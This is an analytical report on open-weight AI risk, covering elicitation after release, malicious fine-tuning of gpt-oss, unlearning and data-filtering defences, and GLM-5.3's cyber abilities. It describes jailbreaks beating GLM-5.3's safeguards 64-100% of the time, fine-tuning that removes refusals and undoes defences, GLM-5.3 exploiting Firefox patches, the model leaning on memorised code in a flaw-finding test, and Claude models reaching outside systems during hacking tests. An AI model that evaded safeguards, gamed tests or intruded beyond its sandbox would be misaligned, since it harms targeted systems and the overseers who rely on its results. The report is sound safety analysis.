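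This contrast underlies Amodei's fear that someone could make a pandemic virus quickly while defences take years. He raised it in the July reply that Anthropic published, to counter the industry letter's claim that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. His example of a best-case defence was Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to get Covid-19 vaccines into use quickly. The first vaccine got emergency authorisation in the US about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which is longer than any lag AISI has measured.

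The weak point in his argument is the word "quickly". An open model could supply the knowledge once it catches up with a closed one, but the Active Site trial suggests that a novice would still need at least some months to master the laboratory work, adding to the buffer. A trained biologist would need much less time. Amodei did not treat the matter as settled either, and wanted testing before release to show which side gains more.

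Some biological defences can start before a virus appears, as soon as someone foresees that models will gain the relevant ability. Toner lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing drugs that work against many viruses. In her view, people had already foreseen by 2025 that models would help novices make known pathogens. If open models trailed closed ones by at most ten months in biology, as they did in hacking that year, the buffer for that ability ran out in 2026.

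## Capability gained after release

Tests of open-weight models, including those behind the estimates of lag, measure what a model can do around the time of its release. After that, people find better ways to use the same weights, and anyone with enough hardware can train them further. A test at release therefore gives a lower bound on what people will eventually do with the model. Researchers call getting a model's full ability out of it "elicitation".

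The developer of a closed model chooses which tools and how much computing power to offer, but anyone who has an open model's weights can apply each new technique to them.

### An early estimate of the gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys improvements that researchers had measured on many different tests. It compares them by estimating how much more computing it would take to train an ordinary model to match the improved one. If a model trained with an amount of computing C does as well after the improvement as an ordinary model trained with 5C, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train,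 so the gain was more than 20.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain on some tests | One-off cost, as a share of the original training | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Running it as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
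| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Same |

Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The survey cited an estimate of $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4. At that price, 1% is $500,000, and some fine-tuning cost less than 0.01%, or $5,000. A great many organisations that could not have trained GPT-4 could therefore have paid for one of these improvements.

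The survey relied on other researchers' results, and the team had little confidence in any single estimate. Most gains applied to only one kind of task, and the combined effect of several improvements was unknown. Developers now build many of these techniques into a model before release. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss could already reason at length and use a web browser when it came out, so outsiders had less to add than the 2023 figures suggest.

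### Retries, better instructions and more computing

Cheap improvements can still make a large difference in hacking, where an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker eight hours on an H100 chip, costing less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. The attacker used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding model from Alibaba on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. At first, the model solved 58% of them on average.

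The team tried five changes: more attempts, more steps per attempt, instructions that the model rewrote after each failure, training on the model's own successes, and a redesign of the software around it. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Within the $36 budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level, to above 80%. Training on only 33 of the model's successful attempts also helped it with puzzles it had not seen.

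Retrying works only when a failed attempt doesn't reduce the attacker's chances. Someone can attack a copy of a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. An attacker with one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing. The puzzles were easy and the model is now old, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to current models, but attackers can make the same changes to any open model.

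The best recent measurements are of the effect of extra computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests with different limits on the number of tokens an agent could use on each hacking task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best current models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million.

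AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the test has not measured the most the model can do.

Extra computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as with code or an exploit. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so testing this year's models with a limit that was adequate for last year's can miss much of what they can do.

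AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models limited each attempt at a narrow task to 2.5 million tokens, so it probably understated what an attacker could get from the model with longer runs. As computing gets cheaper, a run that is too expensive for most attackers on release day may become affordable a year later.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Retraining a model for harm takes more money and skill than rewriting its instructions. OpenAI tried retraining gpt-oss for harm before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a budget of over a million dollars who could use OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods but could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

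The team trained the model to answer public and private sets of biology questions using a web browser. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it had lagged furthest behind experts in early tests. OpenAI's four tests covered practical know-how that is hard to find in print, errors in protocols, long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and troubleshooting protocols that scientists had written from their own work and never put online.

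The retrained model scored higher than the experts on the long written answers but lower at finding errors in protocols, even after the extra practice. Overall, it mostly scored below o3 and matched or slightly beat the other open models. Part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer. Taking the most common of many answers from the model did not help.

The cyber training improved the model much less. The team trained it on 264 hacking challenges that were at high-school or college level or had no set level, then tested it on professional challenges and five simulated networks. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On the networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints.

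Wallace and colleagues found that the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its performance. The retrained model did not try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from weak general skills as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Training it on successful attempts by a stronger model, a precursor of o3, did not help either. This result is a reason not to assume, as the 2023 survey might suggest, that pairing an older model with a newer one always improves it.

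The team also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching a copy of open-source code for flaws, but on a live network they would probably expose the attacker.

OpenAI relied on these results when it decided to publish the weights, but the paper acknowledges that a real attacker might do better. The training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the agent's tools were basic, and the team did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The paper also cautions that developers should consider absolute risk, because a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous level.

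This was a much harder test than most open models get. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before release. The result is good evidence that a million dollars of specialist training did not make gpt-oss good at hacking. It is weaker evidence about later models, because gpt-oss was limited by its general skill as an agent, which developers have since improved a great deal in newer models.

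### GLM-5.3 and the scale of a further training run

Z.ai achieved the large gain that OpenAI's simulated attacker did not. GLM-5.3 has the same base model (the product of the initial pretraining run) as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 attributes "every gain" to post-training. The score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests agents on long command-line tasks, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled.

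Z.ai had built the training system for this earlier. Its technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which one process generates the model's attempts and another updates its weights, so that neither waits for the other. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company applied the GLM-5.2 recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces for GLM-5.3. Z.ai has not disclosed the data it used.

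Z.ai wrote that its model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training increased. Some of this gain was to be expected, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. If general practice at long computer tasks also contributed, a developer could make a model much better at hacking while mostly trying to make it a better programmer.

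The GLM-5.2 that people tested in June was therefore built on a base model that could be trained to do much more. But Z.ai had that base model, its own practice tasks and the systems to run them at scale, while outsiders have only the finished weights of GLM-5.2.

### Who else could afford it

Other AI developers are the obvious candidates to add capability to a released model, followed by large technology companies and some governments. In his Interconnects post on GLM-5.3, Lambert credits Z.ai's result to a very skilled team that probably uses computing more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. Money alone would not buy that expertise, though it could buy some of the practice tasks used in training.

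A criminal gang might raise a million dollars and still lack the staff to retrain a model. Retraining a model of GLM-5.3's size, 753 billion parameters, also takes far more hardware than running it once. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which need less hardware to run, but only three versions that users had trained further. Attackers would have no reason to publish theirs, so the count is better evidence of how few people do this openly than of how many can.

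Only one organisation has to pay for further training, so the cost per attacker is the wrong figure to use. If a developer or security company trains an open model to find security flaws and publishes the result, every attacker can use the improved model for the price of running it. That organisation may mean no harm, since Wallace and colleagues pointed out that dangerous ability can be a by-product of training for ordinary science or defensive security.

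Newer models may also reduce the skill required. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve another model through further training. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 on it, and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. This is only an early sign, because the models improved in such tests are small, but an attacker without machine-learning engineers may eventually be able to use a model instead.

### Defences inside the weights

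Users can remove trained refusals, so lasting protection would require leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights or making it very hard to restore.

Some developers have tried to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject after pretraining and make it hard to restore. Unlearning methods adjust the finished model to remove the knowledge, and tamper-resistant training aims to stop fine-tuning from bringing it back. Developers of these defences often report that they survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the defences, the best last for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The more durable defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

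Even harmless fine-tuning can undo some defences. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, in this case biological threats. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly made the technique ineffective.

#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning the subject. They removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program flagged documents by searching for terms on a list. In the two-stage version, a small language model then read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The stricter version skipped the second check and discarded about 8% of the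 pretraining documents.

The models did no better than chance on questions about the filtered subject that didn't list possible answers, and the team saw no loss of ability in other areas. The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining.

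That is a major improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. This would cost roughly $150 at the chip prices that Wei, Stroebl and colleagues used, whereas OpenAI's simulated attacker had more than a million dollars. Casper and colleagues say more generally that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to collect the training text.

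Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The team thought a model that depends on a search engine offers limited extra help, because the attacker could have used the search engine directly. But a model that already understands the subject may be better at knowing what to look for, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

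OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous documents and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found no sign that the cut had reduced gpt-oss's biology scores. The two studies are compatible because halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work on whole scientific fields but to work poorly on narrow topics or on behaviour such as refusing.

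Cybersecurity is a harder case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, and a developer that removed all of it would have a worse programming model to sell. A filter on pretraining documents also cannot block an ability that a model learns later by trial and error, which is how GLM-5.3 gained its new skill.

#### Removable modules

With filtering, a developer must give knowledge of a subject to every user or to none, unless it pays to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, GRAM, which adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the program always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the rest of the network, so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in that module. The developer can switch the module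 off, or delete it before publishing the weights and keep the full model for trusted customers.

The team tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced models that behaved much like five separately filtered ones, at about a fifth of the cost. Removal also worked better as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the team labelled only half the training text by subject, as might happen with a careless filter, GRAM's models did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Filtered models did as well as one 85% of the way through, because they had learned from the text the filter missed. The 60% figure overstates how much GRAM's models knew about those subjects, because much of an ordinary model's early progress on any subject is just learning how language works.

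The attack in this study used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and the team expected a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. GLM-5.3 is 150 times larger than the largest model the team trained. The team also did not know whether the separation would remain after post-training, which every commercial model goes through.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this last problem. Its method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts models, in which only some groups of parameters, called experts, process each token. REX adds new experts to a model, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and deletes those experts from the public version. It is designed to keep the public model safe through the ordinary fine-tuning that users do after release. Like GRAM, REX works only if the hazardous subject can be separated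 from the useful knowledge around it.

### What a safety margin has to cover

Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that protective measures should start at a level of ability below the one people consider hazardous, leaving a "safety buffer" for later improvements. Developers have adopted the idea in general terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes a policy in which the developer says it may test more often or change its alert level if progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. The review gave that policy 25% for how it accounts for gains after training, partly because the policy did not explain which improvements the buffer was meant to cover. Testing more often is a reasonable plan for a closed model, but an open model's buffer has to be large enough on the day of release.

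Part of the safety margin has to make up for the limits of the test. Suppose a government decides that an open model becomes dangerous when it can complete 80% of hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours. Testers who allow 2.5 million tokens per task find that a model manages two-hour tasks, a twentieth of the threshold. With 50 million tokens it manages 14-hour tasks, as in AISI's results, which is just over a third of the threshold. Most of the apparent margin came from the token limit. Using the smaller limit, AISI found that the length of tasks models can manage doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model that manages 14-hour tasks is about seven months of progress from the threshold.

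Testers can shrink this part by spending more. They can keep raising the token limit until scores stop improving, use good agent software and retrain the model as OpenAI did. If the developer's case for release depends on filtered data, testers should also give the model the missing documents and fine-tune it on them, because that combination defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. A small developer may not be able to afford all of this, and would then need a larger margin.

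The rest has to cover what nobody can test yet, such as better training methods, cheaper computing and help from newer models. A period of limited access before release can provide some evidence. Casper and colleagues suggest first letting customers fine-tune a model through the developer's interface, so the developer can see the results while it can still change its plans. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 about two weeks before publishing the weights. That is enough time to find obvious problems, but a serious retraining effort could take longer.

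How long a period of later gains the margin must cover depends on which open models are released next. If a stronger one appears within six months, most attackers will switch to it, and later gains in the old model will add little risk. If governments or developers stop open releases at some capability threshold, no stronger open model will replace the last one released below it. People who want an unrestricted model will work on improving that one, for years if necessary, so it needs the largest margin.

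## Cyber capability in 2026 as the first test

In April 2026 several people predicted serious harm if criminals got a model that could hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview. In late August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which builds exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. No other field has yet had both a specific warning about a level of ability and an open-weight model that reached that level.

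### The warnings of April

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. The model could find complicated flaws, but the company was most concerned that it could also turn a flaw into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete chain. Some outsiders doubted that the model was so unusual. Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion to the first tests used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, many of which were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On newer, harder tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits.

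*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the strongest public warnings. In its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic said that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, said that Mythos would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (attacks that use flaws the software's makers do not yet know about) for nearly all software. "It would be chaos," he wrote. On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states.

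The statement that the fallout "could be severe" is consistent with almost any outcome. Wiblin and Mowshowitz made stronger claims, though in the quoted passages they don't give a date or say how much damage would count.

They were also describing Mythos as it was in April, when hardly anyone had used such a model to repair the software it could attack. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, the defenders in Project Glasswing had been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore tests a milder situation than the one they were describing.

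### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

Z.ai published its own comparison with Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The reporters Baptista and Chen give the figures.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
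| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The two models were level at finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 was much worse at exploiting them. Giving GLM-5.3 four more hours added 25 completed tasks, while Mythos 5 completed another 66. On these figures, the open model served defenders better than attackers, since a defender mostly needs to find a flaw and an attacker has to exploit it. But most attackers could not get Mythos 5, so GLM-5.3's value to them depended on how much it improved on the other tools they could get.

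GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3, which had overtaken GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, while CAISI tested Kimi K3, and their setups may have differed, so the gap is only a rough guide. Other testers also found that GLM-5.3 was more capable than earlier models. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

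Anthropic's assessment of 29 September compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview itself. Blog Donweb, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That is 12.2% against 13.7% if both models had 410 attempts. With that many attempts, chance would often produce a difference of two or three percentage points, so the result doesn't show that either model is better at building exploits. The real difference could be several points in either direction.

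GLM-5.3 ranks lower on Epoch AI's broader index. Counting back from its release, its score matches those of closed models from January or February, and Mythos Preview was a big jump on the index in April. So although GLM-5.3 built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, it was probably weaker at hacking overall.

The security company Irregular tested something closer to a whole attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. This followed a progression that the company had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, released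 in December 2025.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores for finding flaws. In a separate test, researchers inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. The remembered version lacks the inserted flaw, so any difference between the two versions is a clue. Remembering the code doesn't help find a flaw that nobody has noticed, because the remembered copy contains it too. According to Irregular, closed models also do this, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on comparisons between models.

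Neither CAISI's assessment nor Anthropic's measures harm. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* notes that, besides a working exploit, a real campaign requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money. The assessments also can't show how many attackers will use the model, or how many would have succeeded with the tools they already had.

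### The weakness of its safeguards

GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got around them with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their usual safeguards. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, though defenders can benefit from the same ability. In Irregular's scenarios, the model refused nothing, so the testers didn't need to bypass its safeguards.

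CAISI had already called the performance of GLM-5.2 on safeguards and security "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Better refusals would have delayed the least skilled attackers but probably not the rest, because anyone who runs the weights can train the refusals away. The figures from 64% to 100% describe people who haven't done that. These figures show how little effort it takes to misuse GLM-5.3, which mostly affects the number of attackers, N₁ in the formula for added risk.

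Anthropic tested its own model, Claude, against a competitor's, using techniques it chose itself. Other closed models are easier to trick than Claude was in that test. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who could have tricked one of those models gains less from GLM-5.3 than an attacker whose only alternative was Claude.

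### The gap between a fix and an update

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix for a security flaw appears in the published code before the next version reaches users. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI call this interval the "patch gap". Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. This used to protect users fairly well, because few people had the skill and patience to work out the flaw from a small change in the code.

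*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do that work. The team gave the model the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version and gave it no further help. The model identified which changes concerned security and chose which flaws to use. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

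It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took it 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, according to the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU. Ament and colleagues estimate that Firefox has 200 million users, and such a page could have taken their saved passwords or the cookies that keep them logged in.

The attack was less dependable than its six successes in six attempts suggest. LINUX.ORG.RU reports that each attack also needed the same unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered every time. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after the researchers reported it, and that one fix broke all six attacks. Whether GLM-5.3 would have found a substitute is unknown. However, finding an unknown flaw six times is harder than studying published fixes, and eliminating the patch gap would not have removed the flaw.

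The team also targeted Chrome but failed after spending about $100,000. That fits the earlier point that harm should reach easier targets first. But one failure with one model is weak reassurance for Chrome's users, since a better model might succeed.

Closed models could do similar work some months earlier. Anthropic's study of N-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that already have a published fix, found by June that Mythos Preview could build 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose code Microsoft doesn't publish. Anthropic's publicly available models built fewer exploits when the company switched off their safeguards. These results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because GLM-5.3 could choose which fixes to work from, as a real attacker can.

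Lambert uses the Firefox study to argue that an attacker must complete several steps before anyone is harmed. A hacker who has the exploit still has to put it on a website and get people to visit. That is true, but criminals have long experience of luring people to websites. By contrast, Anthropic says that building exploits used to be limited most by a shortage of reverse-engineering skill (the ability to work out how software functions without its makers' help).

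The study also suggests that software makers could ship fixes sooner after publishing the code, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws behind them.

### Lambert's claim and "Black October"

On 6 October Lambert wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that security incidents would have become more common and that the leak would have been bad for society, but that it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the threshold people feared. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Blog Donweb, reporting on Lambert's post the next day, said that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

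Lambert also said that people who warned about current open-weight models were making a testable prediction, and that he expected it to prove wrong. People debating open weights had seldom made such predictions before.

The inference from August to April is the weak part of his claim. Defenders in Project Glasswing had months to find flaws and begin fixing them before GLM-5.3 arrived. If the same ability had been available to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started together. Five quiet weeks might mean that the model was never very dangerous or that the head start worked, which imply opposite policies for the next model. Five weeks is also a short time for a criminal group to adopt a new tool and carry out attacks, and for those attacks to be discovered.

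Within about two weeks, developers and researchers had disclosed critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage code. Reports of hacks increased too. Someone coined the name "Black October" for the moment when, in Lambert's summary, the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. In the last days of the month, news came that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals and that hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars.

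On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he was no cyber expert. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He thought people who already expected trouble from AI might call it fine, but others would not. He gave more credit to those in AI safety who had written of a new period of instability, and counted Mowshowitz's warning among the more reasonable ones, because there had been some chaos, though so far only at companies that run large digital products. He did not consider Binance good evidence, because the crypto industry has a long history of hacks.

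Lambert treated the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. The same strain could equally mean that attackers were gaining on defenders. His post offers a better test than the word "disaster" did in April. He distinguishes a world where technology companies must work extra hard to keep everyone secure from one where public infrastructure goes down. The events he described in October fit the first.

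### Tracing harm to open models

The name "Black October" refers to AI models in general, and much of what happened that month was disclosure, in which someone finds a flaw and reports it, as defenders are supposed to do. A rush of disclosures may mean that attackers have new tools, but new tools for defenders will also produce one, and in 2026 both groups had them.

The timing suggests that closed models started the surge in vulnerability reports. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports that 21 organisations recorded about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The count began to rise in April, when Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 did not yet exist. Open models may have added to the later counts, which don't separate flaws found with open models from those found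 with closed ones.

Even with the attacker's code, investigators have difficulty tracing an attack to a model, because another model or a person could have written the same program. The developer of a closed model has better evidence because it keeps records of what its model did. Anthropic disclosed four of the clearest cases in 2026 of AI systems breaking into real organisations, in which its Claude models reached outside systems during hacking tests.

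Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own model's intrusions, even though it had complete records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and identified three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and when the company found them in August, it discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

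When GLM-5.3 runs on a private computer, no such records reach Z.ai or anyone else who might publish them. As long as this is true, the best-documented incidents will therefore involve closed models, even if criminals prefer open ones. The absence of a publicly attributed attack by 6 October is what one would expect if GLM-5.3 had caused no harm, and roughly what one would expect if it had caused a moderate amount. It does count against the most extreme predictions, because widespread failures of hospitals, banks or power grids would have been obvious even if nobody could name the model responsible.

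A fair estimate of the harm from open models must also subtract the harm they prevented. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated. Both could be partly right, because a defence spreads only to organisations that install it. The benefit is also as hard to count as the harm, since nobody reports attacks that failed because a flaw had already been fixed.

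Analysts could learn more by looking for a break in the data at the end of August. If open weights matter, attackers should begin to exploit flaws sooner after a fix appears, and the change should be greatest among groups that had no access to strong closed models. But closed models also improved during those months, and defenders disclosed more flaws, which gave attackers more fixes to study. Separating these influences would require dated records of individual attacks, which victims often don't publish.

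### A jump, an acceleration or neither

The harm to expect from the surge in recorded flaws depends on the share of them that attackers exploit. In a hypothetical example, people record 10,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 2% of them, or 200. If AI tools double the number recorded the next year and the share stays at 2%, attackers exploit 400.

A stable share would therefore be less reassuring than it sounds. If the extra flaws were all obscure and of little use to criminals, attackers would still exploit 200, and the share would fall to 1%. Even a count of exploited flaws is a poor measure of damage, because a flaw counts once whether it affected one small firm or ten thousand.

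A yearly share would also reveal little about a model whose weights came out in late August, as GLM-5.3's did. Suppose researchers recorded a third of the second year's flaws after the release, and attackers exploited 3% of those instead of 2%. The rate for those flaws would be half again as high, but the share for the whole year would rise only from 2% to about 2.3%. Attackers also begin to exploit some flaws months after disclosure, so flaws recorded in the autumn would have had less time to be counted as exploited.

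The public record up to the end of October looks like an acceleration, though this is a loose judgement based on news reports and counts of flaws, not a count of attacks. The number of serious flaws discovered jumped in the spring, but that followed the restricted release of a closed model. Reports of hacks increased in October, but by Lambert's account the chaos had stayed with companies that run large digital products, well short of a "disaster". Closed models and the flood of new disclosures could explain that increase as well as GLM-5.3 could. Lambert's account on 6 October has therefore held up better than Wiblin's as a description of what followed an open release in August. Neither has been tested for April.

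That judgement could change soon, because people, rather than the model, account for some of the delay in harm. In July, experts told Axios for *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that AI would eventually find and fix flaws before attackers could use them, and help people write code without such flaws. But for the next two to three years, they expected attackers to automate before defenders saw the gains. GLM-5.3 was released at the start of that period.

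## Thresholds proposed for when openness should stop

Developers and lawmakers have tried to decide in advance which models need stricter release rules. Most use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the rules change.

A usable threshold specifies a harm, a test that stands in for it, a limit on the test result, a tester, and what happens to a model that exceeds the limit. Suppose a government wants to prevent the publication of any model that would let a beginner shut down a power grid. Testers cannot cause real blackouts, but they could measure the share of attacks that succeed on a simulated grid. The limit has to be below the level at which real attacks would work, because people will improve the model after release. Ideally, the tester does not profit from the release. The rule also has to state what happens to a model over the limit, or the developer will decide that when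 the model is finished and customers are waiting.

If a closed model exceeds the threshold, its developer can keep selling it with stronger safeguards, but the developer of an open model can only withhold the weights, delay their release or limit who gets them.

### Training compute

The best-known legal threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, and it is based on the computation used to train a model rather than on the finished model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication). Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators, but not if their model carries systemic risk. They may still publish the weights of such a model, but they must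 evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, just as closed developers must.

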